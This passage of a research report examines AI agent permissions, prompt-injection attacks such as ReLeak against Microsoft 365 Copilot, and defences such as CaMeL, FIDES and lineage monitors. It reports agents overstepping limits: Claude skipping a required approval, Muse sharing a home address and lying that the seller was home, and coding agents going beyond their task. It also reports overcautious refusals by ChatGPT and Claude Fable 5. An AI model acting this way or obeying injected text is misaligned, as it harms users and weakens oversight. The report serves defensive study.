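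Enforcing a rule perfectly does not correct a mistake made in deriving it. If the model turns the instruction into a rule that covers only the auditor's messages, ordinary code will apply that rule without error, and the ledger can still go to a stranger. The owner could catch the mistake by reading the compiled rule, if the system shows it and the owner can understand it.

The weakest form of enforcement is to rely on the agent to comply. An automated reviewer, which is a separate AI model that allows or blocks actions, can handle a sentence like the owner's, but its decisions may vary (a later section covers how well such reviewers perform). Deterministic enforcement checks actions against fixed rules in ordinary code, without an AI model's judgement. In some systems, a model writes new checking code for each request. Michael and Roesner do not count this as deterministic, because the model's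 output can vary or be manipulated by a prompt injection.

### A survey of 21 proposed systems

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems proposed between 2024 and 2026. Eight came from peer-reviewed publications, twelve from preprints and one from an open-source project without a paper. They checked the systems for three qualities: little effort for the user, a formal specification, and deterministic enforcement. A specification is formal if it is based on an established theory or notation with an exact meaning, such as a typed rule language.

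Of the 21 systems, twelve keep the user's effort low, eleven have formal specifications, and twelve have deterministic enforcement. Michael and Roesner conclude that none fully achieves all three. The accounts example shows why, because the sentence that is easiest for the owner to write is also the hardest to make exact.

However, Michael and Roesner list a system called FORGE among those that accept natural-language rules, those with formal specifications and those with deterministic enforcement. They don't comment on the overlap and name two other systems, AC4A and PRUDENTIA, as the closest to combining the three. FORGE may therefore be nearer to that goal than the headline finding implies. It still uses an AI model to compile the user's sentence, so a misread "only" could reach the enforcement code, and its implementation remains unverified.

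The count of twelve systems with deterministic enforcement includes some that ask the user to judge each action. Michael and Roesner include these because no AI makes the decision. Three systems, including PRUDENTIA, work this way at least in part. Repeated questions are a poor substitute for a rule when the user wants the assistant to work on the accounts unsupervised.

Only six of the proposals clearly let users edit or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those allow this only between sessions. Two other systems update the policy based on which actions the user allows or denies, but provide no way to prevent or reverse the update. If a user approves one message that contains a salary, such a system could treat sharing salaries as acceptable from then on.

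### Tests of five products in May and June 2026

Commercial products did worse than the proposals on most of these measures. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested two chatbots with connected accounts, two desktop agents and an agent that controls a remote browser. They opened new accounts, connected a Gmail account or a folder where the product allowed it, and asked for tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under every available setting, then revoked the access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

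| Product | Limits the user could set | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Claude sometimes acted without asking under "Needs approval" |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | They found no way to approve in advance or turn the prompts off |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | None for the remote browser | The agent used Gmail there without asking |
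| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Approval of access to files and folders | The user could not withdraw access within the app, and an old session kept it when reopened |
| Codex (desktop, mainly for coding) | Approval of actions, or an optional automated reviewer | The reviewer was off by default; once on, it covered every tool in the session |

These results apply to the products as they were then, with models such as Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. ChatGPT, for example, has since gained the permission settings described earlier.

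The result for Claude is the most interesting because the user had set an explicit limit. The user had selected "Needs approval" for creating drafts, but Claude created an email draft without showing an approval prompt. The browser's log showed the tool call tagged as not requiring approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026.

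A user who selects "Needs approval" already knows that the assistant will create drafts on request, so the setting is only useful if it adds a second decision after the request. Claude removed that decision by treating the request as the approval. The inference was arguably correct, since users had asked for an email, and an unsent draft does little harm. But users could not turn this behaviour off without blocking or disconnecting the tool.

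How it happened is less certain. Michael and Roesner attribute it to a hidden automated reviewer, but they could not see inside the product, and a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. But the log shows that the software let the call through without an approval, so the model ignoring its instructions was not the only failure.

ChatGPT erred in the other direction. It refused to send an email containing the words "Ignore all previous instructions", citing OpenAI's safety checks. The text resembled a common prompt injection, but the user had asked for it. Both products overrode the user's choice based on a judgement the user could not see or adjust.

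### How Muse came to give out a home address

A case from late September 2026 shows what can happen when an assistant infers permission. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Meta's Muse handle the buyers as an experiment. Within a day, a stranger came to his home late in the evening to collect it. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse had accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and given the buyer the address. When the buyer arrived, Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about the arrangement.

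The buyer left without the keyboard after about 20 minutes. Robb and the buyer later made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

Accounts differ on whether Robb had authorised any of this. Kanchwala (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address*, describes a sale completed without the seller's approval and attributes that claim to Robb. The Guardian, which reviewed messages from the exchange, said in a headline that Muse gave out the address "without permission". EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that, by Robb's account, a standing setting for Marketplace messages let Muse arrange the pickup, but he expected Muse to ask again before anyone visited.

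Both descriptions can be true, because "may reply to buyers" is about as open as "only send totals to the auditor". Muse's messages went progressively further beyond it:

- Answering questions about the keyboard is plainly a reply to a buyer.
- Accepting an offer is also done by message, but it commits the seller to a deal.
- Giving out the address affects the seller's safety as well as the sale.
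- Saying that Robb was at home was false, and no permission to reply could make it true.

The address is the clearest example of information given for one purpose and used for another. *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) calls it the seller's pickup address. A seller who enters a pickup address is normally saying where a handover could take place once both sides have agreed on a time. Muse was not wrong to connect the address with the sale, since a buyer would eventually need it, but Muse used it as permission to invite a particular stranger that evening. The setting allowed Muse to send messages but didn't specify when a message could include the address.

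A stricter check on outgoing messages might not have helped. According to SiliconANGLE, Muse's checking agent, Sentinel, looks for an existing policy that authorises each transfer out of the user's virtual machine. If Sentinel treated the Marketplace setting as such a policy, it would have allowed a message containing the address. Sentinel would have enforced the policy correctly, and the fault would be that Muse's software had derived too broad a policy.

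In this case, it would have been fairly easy to write a structured rule that holds any message containing the home address until the seller has confirmed a time. Unlike "totals", an address is known text that ordinary code can search for, at least if the assistant doesn't reword it. Meta could apply such a rule to every seller by default, so that no user has to think of it. The false statement is harder to catch with a rule, because code can't check whether "I'm here" is true without Robb's location, so it has to be addressed in training. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should basically never lie to anyone it interacts with, which would include a buyer, but the constitution doesn't apply to Meta's models.

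### Staying within permissions but exceeding the task

Programmers describe something similar to Robb's experience with a consumer assistant. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more. The participants used coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, which mostly work on files and run commands.

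One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another interviewee found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README, the document that introduces a project. Neither agent necessarily exceeded its permissions, but both went beyond the scope of their task.

Salerno and colleagues cannot say how common this is, because the examples come from a few people's recollections and the survey didn't measure them. They drafted a question on unexpected behaviour but dropped it after a trial because the fixed answers felt too restrictive.

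The survey shows that practitioners judge a permission by whether it suits the task. Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that did not match what they had asked for, and 81.3% were more likely to grant one with clearly bounded access. An assistant that works across several systems would have trouble meeting some of their conditions, since 58.9% would never let an agent access their email or other personal information. However, these respondents were thinking about coding agents, which seldom need email access, and someone who wants an assistant's help with a birthday dinner would find it hard to refuse such access.

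Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended. Michael and Roesner's three stages help show why this is difficult. A folder permission is easy to enforce, but the limits of "change this project" have to be inferred from the request, and a change in one project sometimes requires a change in another. If the software restricts the agent to one folder, it will block some legitimate work, but if it lets a model decide which other folders the task needs, the user is again relying on inferred permission.

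A user's refusals raise the same problem of interpretation. One interviewee, using Codex in a mode meant to ask for permission, turned down several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued the task another way. This may have been proper, since an agent that can finish a job without a sensitive file should usually do so. But the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had meant to set by refusing.

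Salerno and colleagues think users need a way to specify how much a refusal covers. A user might be refusing only to let the agent read a password file, or might be ruling out anything that requires the password. In the accounts example, suppose the owner doesn't want the auditor to have the ledger, and presses "deny" when the assistant asks to email it to him or her. Because the button records only an objection to the email, an assistant that treats the denial as a refusal of one tool call could upload the ledger to a shared folder that the auditor can open.

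## Instructions hidden in what the assistant reads

An assistant reads emails, web pages and files from people other than the user. Prompt injection is text in this material that the assistant wrongly treats as an instruction.

### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

Unlike a mail program, which can display a message containing the word "delete" without deleting anything, a language model does not keep commands separate from the other text it reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent's software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the result of every tool call into a single string for the model. Markers in the string show where each part came from, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than an email's, but a skilfully written email can sometimes overcome that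 training.

On 3 December 2026, security researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed three attacks, together called ReLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can read a company's emails, chats and files. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. The employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee asks Copilot for something ordinary and Copilot retrieves that email along with others, Copilot follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker's server.

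Researchers at Cato built the three attacks described in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), although the headline suggests criminals did. Microsoft had fixed all three by 15 November, and Cato knows of no real-world use. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year since they exposed a similar flaw. Criminals are trying the method too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and an AI assistant.

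### Why connected systems make theft easier

To steal data through hidden instructions, an attacker needs an assistant that reads text strangers can write, has access to private data, and can send data out. *The Shorthand Guide to Everything Agentic Security* credits the programmer Simon Willison with naming this combination the "lethal trifecta". An assistant connected to several systems often has all three. For example, it might read hidden instructions on a web page, retrieve private data from a shared drive, and send that data out through a chat service, even though each connection looks harmless on its own.

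With *a* sources of outside text, *b* private stores and *c* outward channels, there are *a* × *b* × *c* possible routes for a leak. Two sources, three stores and two channels make twelve routes, and a third channel adds six more. A mailbox can fill all three roles, since strangers can write to it, it holds private messages and it can send them. Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, reports an earlier Copilot flaw that exposed emails and two-factor login codes. Such codes can help a thief get into accounts the user never connected to the assistant.

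Taking away any one ingredient prevents this kind of theft, but other harms remain:

| What the user removes | Why the theft fails | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text from strangers | Nobody outside can plant an instruction | The assistant can leak data by mistake, as Shane Mac's Bot did |
| Private data | There is nothing worth stealing | Hidden text can trigger a purchase or a post in the user's name |
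| Outward channels | The data has no way out | Hidden text can get files deleted or a summary falsified |

The ways data can leave a system are easy to overlook. One ReLeak attack sent data out through the address of an image, which few people would count as sending a message. According to Microsoft's documentation, the isolated environment where Copilot runs code blocked outbound traffic, but AIAIAI.FYI reports that the block failed.

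*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an attack that causes harm without leaking data. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Hidden text in a marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

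### What the tests measured

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on tests of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, as they stood on 17 July 2026, that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. The evaluators ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks aimed at irreversible harm such as financial fraud or leaked data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions. In Codex's Auto-review mode, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

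Anthropic therefore paid for a comparison between its own models and a competitor's. The attacks were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so no model in the results faced an attacker who had adapted to that model. This could have hurt the newer Claude models' results if attacks carry over within a model family, or helped them if Anthropic had already trained away the older model's weaknesses. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection and did not test the safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

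By a common rule of thumb, zero successes in *n* independent trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 720 trials, that limit is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario are hardly independent, and counting each of the 72 scenarios as one trial raises the limit to about 4%.

Nearly all the resistance measured in the Claude result came from the models themselves, and the automated reviewer added little. With no reviewer and no approval prompts, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average, or about two attempts in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 19.03% with full access, so Auto-review made a large difference for that model.

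Weeks later the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, explains that the attack got the agent to run harmful code from a downloaded file. In a few cases the reviewer blocked the agent's attempt to stop that code. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked, while Rehberger looked for one that would work.

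*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent test for email and office work, using simulated mailboxes, calendars, files, Slack channels, bank accounts and travel bookings. With no added defence, 1.5% of 949 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, none against GPT-5.5 and 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. Here an OpenAI model did better than an Anthropic one, the reverse of the July result, although Trajectory Labs did not test GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the attacks in their benchmark rather than immunity. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the setting resembled a security test.

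In OpenAI's own August tests, described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, hidden instructions succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time against the three GPT-5.6 models. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher average, 19.6%, for agents that work by typing commands. The rates for its 19 models, many of them small or old, ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The rate evidently depends on the attacks and the setting as well as the model, so none of these figures gives the chance that a hostile email will hijack a particular user's assistant.

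### Separating the planner from the reader

One defence is to keep text from untrusted sources away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern, and in 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues turned it into a working system called CaMeL.

Take the small company from the previous section. A supplier emails to ask whether the company has paid an invoice, and the owner tells the assistant to answer from the accounts. Suppose an attacker has broken into the supplier's mailbox and added hidden text to the email. The text directs the assistant to put everyone's salary in the reply and to forward the ledger to another address. An ordinary assistant reads the request, the email and the accounts in one stream, and might do both. CaMeL would proceed differently:

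1. A planning model sees the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, opens the accounts, has a second model draft an answer, and sends the draft to the supplier's address in the owner's contacts.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the email and the accounts as variables, whose contents the planning model never sees.
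3. The second model, known as the quarantined model, reads both and drafts the answer. It has no tools, so it cannot forward the ledger, and nothing it writes can add a step to the program. It may still put the salaries in the draft.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the draft's tags, which record that it came from the email and the accounts. If the policy allows only staff to receive accounts data, the interpreter refuses.

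Without the last step, the salaries would be sent out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply and the program sends it. Separating the models prevents injected tool calls, but stopping injected content requires the tags.

The tags are a simple form of lineage, a record of which data each message was made from. Because they track a draft's sources but not its content, this policy would also block an honest "yes, we paid on Tuesday". The owner would have to approve the message or write an exception for suppliers' own invoices.

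### Labelling the data

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, relies on two labels for every piece of data. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything made from several sources takes the stricter result. It is untrusted if any source is, and its permitted readers are only those allowed to read every source. If the owner and the supplier may read the email, and the owner and the bookkeeper may read the accounts, then only the owner may read a draft made from both:

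{owner, supplier} ∩ {owner, bookkeeper} = {owner}

Ordinary code then applies two rules to tool calls. A consequential action is allowed only if it is based on trusted data, and information can be sent only if every recipient is a permitted reader. A system can require an outgoing message to pass both rules or either one. The draft from the CaMeL example fails both, because it is untrusted and the supplier is not a permitted reader.

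FIDES has a way to answer the supplier all the same. Its planner works one step at a time instead of writing a complete program, and the software replaces untrusted text with the name of a variable:

1. The planner looks up the supplier's invoices in the accounts and gets a list of five numbers.
2. It asks a quarantined model which of the five the email is about. The software forces the answer to be one of those numbers.
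3. The planner looks at the answer. The hidden text may have caused the wrong choice, but an invoice number has no room for an instruction, so a policy can treat it as safe.
4. The planner finds the payment date and writes the reply itself, without having seen the email.

This reply satisfies the first rule but not the second, since the supplier still isn't allowed to read the accounts. If satisfying either rule is enough, the system sends the message because the owner asked for it. The salaries stay private because the hidden text never reached the model that wrote the reply.

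Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, without the forced-choice feature, on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues later adapted. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none against FIDES with its rules on.

Its guarantee covers data that the assistant sends, but not what an observer can infer from the assistant's choices. If the assistant emails a supplier only when the company's balance is low, the email reveals that the balance is low. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that an attacker can make such leaks efficient.

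### The cost in flexibility

Both designs prevent some legitimate work. These are the shares of harmless AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed in Costa and colleagues' tests:

| Simulated setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

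Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Users often make similar requests, such as "deal with whatever the school's email asks for". This request tells the assistant to take instructions from an email, and the design provides no way to distinguish a good instruction from a bad one.

Ordinary agents also handle such requests badly. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a test of coding assistants by Singh, Yang and Chen, who wrote malicious "issues", the written change requests that programmers pass to an agent. In Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every safeguard.

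CaMeL is also limited because it commits to a program before it sees any data. If the supplier's email contains a second question, the program has no step for it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL cut success on industrial maintenance tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss is greater for assistants that operate a screen, where the planner must prepare for every pop-up in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the approach kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models in that setting.

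The drawback looks smaller when the comparison is with an ordinary agent that has to ask before every consequential action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison using the model o3-mini. The ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks without needing approval, FIDES finished 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, a successor whose planner is given the rules and takes them into account, finished 59.1%. For someone who would otherwise answer every approval request, labels increase what the assistant can do alone.

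### Better models or better architecture

The case for relying on better models has become much stronger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in late 2025, a single strong attack got through that model's safeguards 4.7% of the time, and at least one of a hundred attacks succeeded 63% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5, the 2026 model, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a separate general test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A resistant model also stays flexible, since it can read the school's email and act on the sensible parts.

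General capability alone does not make a model resistant to hidden instructions. In a public contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without leaving a trace in the final reply. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and capability correlated only weakly with robustness. The contestants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would, so these rates are roughly an upper bound. But successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests that the contestants were not running out of ideas.

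A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If a hidden instruction worked on one assistant in a thousand, an attacker who emailed 100,000 of them would succeed about a hundred times. Willison wrote that he "would love to believe" the July result, and Rehberger's attack shows why he was right to hesitate.

The argument for architectural defenses is that they do not depend on the model resisting hidden instructions. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies labels to the commands an agent runs on a computer, tests the extreme case by letting the attacker dictate everything the model writes. Even then no attack succeeded, which is an assurance that training cannot offer.

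However, this assurance depends on assumptions that can fail. CaMeL and FIDES both treat tool descriptions as trusted, but a connector's developer can rewrite them after the user has connected it. Protection can also fail when agents hand work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents CaMeL's separation of planner and reader, without policies on the data, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent included the summary, which contained a hidden instruction, in its request to the next. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Passing such text through a separate data channel fixed this, reducing the attack success rate in their tests from 0.2% to zero.

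The claim that only architecture can solve the problem is therefore nearly right for theft, but too strong in general. A user who cannot accept even a rare leak needs a limit that holds when the model fails, and a better model mainly makes that limit less of a nuisance. Architecture gives less protection against falsified content. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could still make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, and the same trick could make it omit the contract deadline. Their rules can prevent the assistant from acting on a stranger's orders, but the accuracy of the summary still depends on the model that reads the mail.

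## Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

An assistant can break a user's instruction without taking any step that looks forbidden. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, show how with an example close to the company owner's. A user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor summary totals only. The work then goes as follows:

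1. The assistant reads the invoices and a note from a vendor, which contains a prompt injection.
2. Following the hidden instruction, it copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. It asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The approval prompt for the third step looks normal because the user has allowed the mail tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and report.csv is an ordinary name for such a file. If the user approves, the auditor receives the rows the user wanted to withhold.

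An attacker makes this leak more likely, but it can happen without one. An assistant that attached its working spreadsheet instead of the finished summary would produce the same prompt and the same leak.

### Why checking one action at a time is not enough

Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations from cumulative ones. A local violation, such as a message to a prohibited address, is evident from the proposed tool call and its arguments. A cumulative violation is evident only when someone considers the action together with earlier steps.

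A stricter check on each action would not solve this. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, overwrites the report with a confidential inventory, and runs the same upload command again. Only the first upload should be allowed. A check that considers only the command would have to allow both or block both, so it would be wrong about one of them.

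The check could also open the file, which would often work because a list of suppliers and amounts looks different from a single total. But a column of twelve figures could be monthly totals or separate invoices, and no one could tell which without knowing how the assistant made the file.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of content checks that have no memory of the session. The tests used four simulated agents, for shopping, air travel, medicine and finance, all running on the small model GPT-4o mini. One check, Presidio, which recognises personal data in text, stopped much of the unnecessary collection of personal data. But it let through nearly all the violations that depended on earlier steps, such as acting without the user's consent or reusing data the user had asked to have erased.

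### Whether a flow fits its context

In the invoice example, the assistant is allowed to read the rows and to write to the auditor, and the user objects only to the rows reaching the auditor. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), fits this kind of complaint. It holds that people share information within a context, such as a doctor's surgery or a workplace, and that each context has norms about what information is appropriate there and who may pass it on. Nissenbaum developed the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where the information was never secret.

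The theory describes a flow of information by five features, which *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) sets out. Applied to the invoices, they look like this:

| Feature of the flow | What the user allowed | What the assistant proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The company | The company |
| Recipient | The auditor | The auditor |
| Terms on which the information moves | For use in the audit | For use in the audit |
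| Type of information | Totals | Individual invoices |
| Whom it is about | The company as a whole | Each supplier |

The approval prompt correctly shows the recipient, but not the type of information or whom it is about, which are the features that changed.

The same analysis applies when an assistant moves data between accounts, as Shane Mac's Bot did with the bank figures. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which examines what AI systems remember between conversations, argues that legitimate access to data does not make every later transfer legitimate. European data protection law partly addresses this concern by restricting the use of personal data in ways incompatible with the original purpose.

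Contextual integrity can also settle a case where the permissions are unclear. Muse gave out Matt Robb's address, and Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that nobody yet knew whether Muse had exceeded its authorisation. Either way, the disclosure broke the norms of a second-hand sale.

However, the theory does not replace the user's instruction. External auditors routinely inspect individual invoices, so the usual norms of an audit would probably allow sending the rows. This user set a stricter limit, perhaps because the prices are confidential, and an assistant that followed the usual norms would break it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a related criticism by Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, who argue that much AI research uses the theory as a checklist and neglects the practices its norms come from.

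Language models also apply such norms unreliably. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had models play two people in a conversation, one holding private information and the other seeking it. The models shared the information with people who were entitled to it and needed it, but also with people who were not entitled to it.

### Tracking what a file was made from

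Hossain and colleagues address this problem with the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which combines a monitor with an approval screen. The monitor records the assistant's tool calls, with their arguments and effects, and never relies on the assistant's own account of what it did. It uses these records to build the lineage of each file and message.

Write *L*(*z*) for the ancestry of a file *z*, meaning everything it descends from. When the assistant writes a new file *z*′ after reading inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new file inherits all their ancestries:

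*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ *L*(*z*₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

The symbol ⊇ means that the new ancestry contains at least everything on the right. The rule is deliberately cautious, since a file inherits from an input even if the assistant copied nothing from it. In the invoice example, the assistant has read the vendor's note and the raw rows, so:

*L*(report.csv) ⊇ {vendor note, raw invoice rows}

If the assistant then copies report.csv to summary-final.csv, the copy inherits the same ancestry. Renaming or copying a file therefore can't hide where its contents came from, as long as the monitor records each step.

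Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the action's combined effect, compares it with the user's restriction, and returns one of three verdicts. "Unknown" means that the record is too incomplete to judge the action. "Violation" means that the effect would break the restriction, and "allowed" covers everything else. The verdict on sending report.csv depends on its history:

| What the record shows | Verdict |
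|---|---|
| The assistant copied raw rows into the file | Violation |
| The assistant added up the rows and wrote only the sums | Allowed |
| The assistant wrote the sums, but an unrecorded program later changed the file | Unknown |

The first two files are both derived from the raw rows, so a rule that blocked everything derived from those rows would also block the summary the user asked for. Hossain and colleagues therefore judge compliance with "summary totals only" by how the assistant derived the file, which means the record has to show whether the assistant added up the rows or copied them. This is easy if the assistant calls a spreadsheet's sum function, but much harder if it runs a script it has just written or if the model reads the rows and writes the summary itself.

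Redaction raises the same difficulty. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) considers an agent that tries to strip sensitive details from a file before it goes to an outside vendor. The method starts from probabilities for the basic facts and follows the agent's steps to estimate how likely it is that the redacted file is still sensitive. This is more realistic than assuming that redaction always works, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

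Overly cautious inheritance also hinders legitimate work. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* using FORGE. This system, included in Michael and Roesner's survey, also checks an action against what it was built from. They gave a GPT-4o agent the AgentDojo tasks under two policies. The broad policy, taken from FIDES, refuses consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted content. The finer one checks whether the user requested the action and where its arguments came from.

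The agent completed 83.7% of harmless tasks without either policy, 33.2% under the broad policy and 62.5% under the finer one. Both policies reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to below 1%. More detailed lineage recovered over half of the task completions lost under the broad policy, with little loss of security, but the agent still failed noticeably more tasks than without enforcement.

A record can also fail to track text that the model rewords. NeuroTaint, described in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), compares both wording and meaning to follow information through summaries and stored memories. In 400 test scenarios, it found 93.5% of the target flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. It analyses a run afterwards, so it can help explain a leak but cannot stop one.

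Some cumulative violations come from combining releases, regardless of how each file was made. Suppose the assistant sends the auditor a total of $84,000 for all suppliers, and a week later a total of $71,500 for all suppliers except one. Both messages contain only totals, but subtracting one from the other reveals that the missing supplier charged $12,500. To catch this, the monitor would have to compare the new message with what the auditor already has. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes differential privacy, an established method that limits what a series of releases reveals about any individual. It usually works by adding random noise to the figures, which would make them useless for an audit.

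### Four approval screens compared

The ledger's approval screen quotes the user's restriction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. It states the combined effect directly above the buttons. For report.csv, the user reads that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the action would send it to the approved auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind this statement. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the user has to compare the effect with the restriction.

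Hossain and colleagues tested this design on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps. Half of the requests broke the user's restriction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
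|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The ledger: the same facts, assembled into one consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The study's design may explain part of that gain, because the first two screens did not show the user's restriction and the volunteers were reviewing somebody else's task. A real user would have written the restriction and might remember it, at least on a short job.

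The comparison between the log and the ledger is cleaner because both contain the same facts. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The data favour the ledger but are also compatible with no effect. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log and answered slightly more questions about the request correctly.

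It is also unclear why the ledger would help. Unsafe approvals fell by a similar amount for cumulative violations (from 29 to 22 of 80) and local ones (from 10 to 7 of 40), although the gain should be largest for cumulative violations if the ledger helps mainly by assembling the history. There was no gain where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, with 7 of 30 unsafe requests approved on either screen. These groups are small, but the last result is a concern because users most need help with long chains. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for such cases, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

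Even with the ledger, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse in ordinary use, where violations are rare and approval easily becomes a habit.

### The monitor as an automatic block

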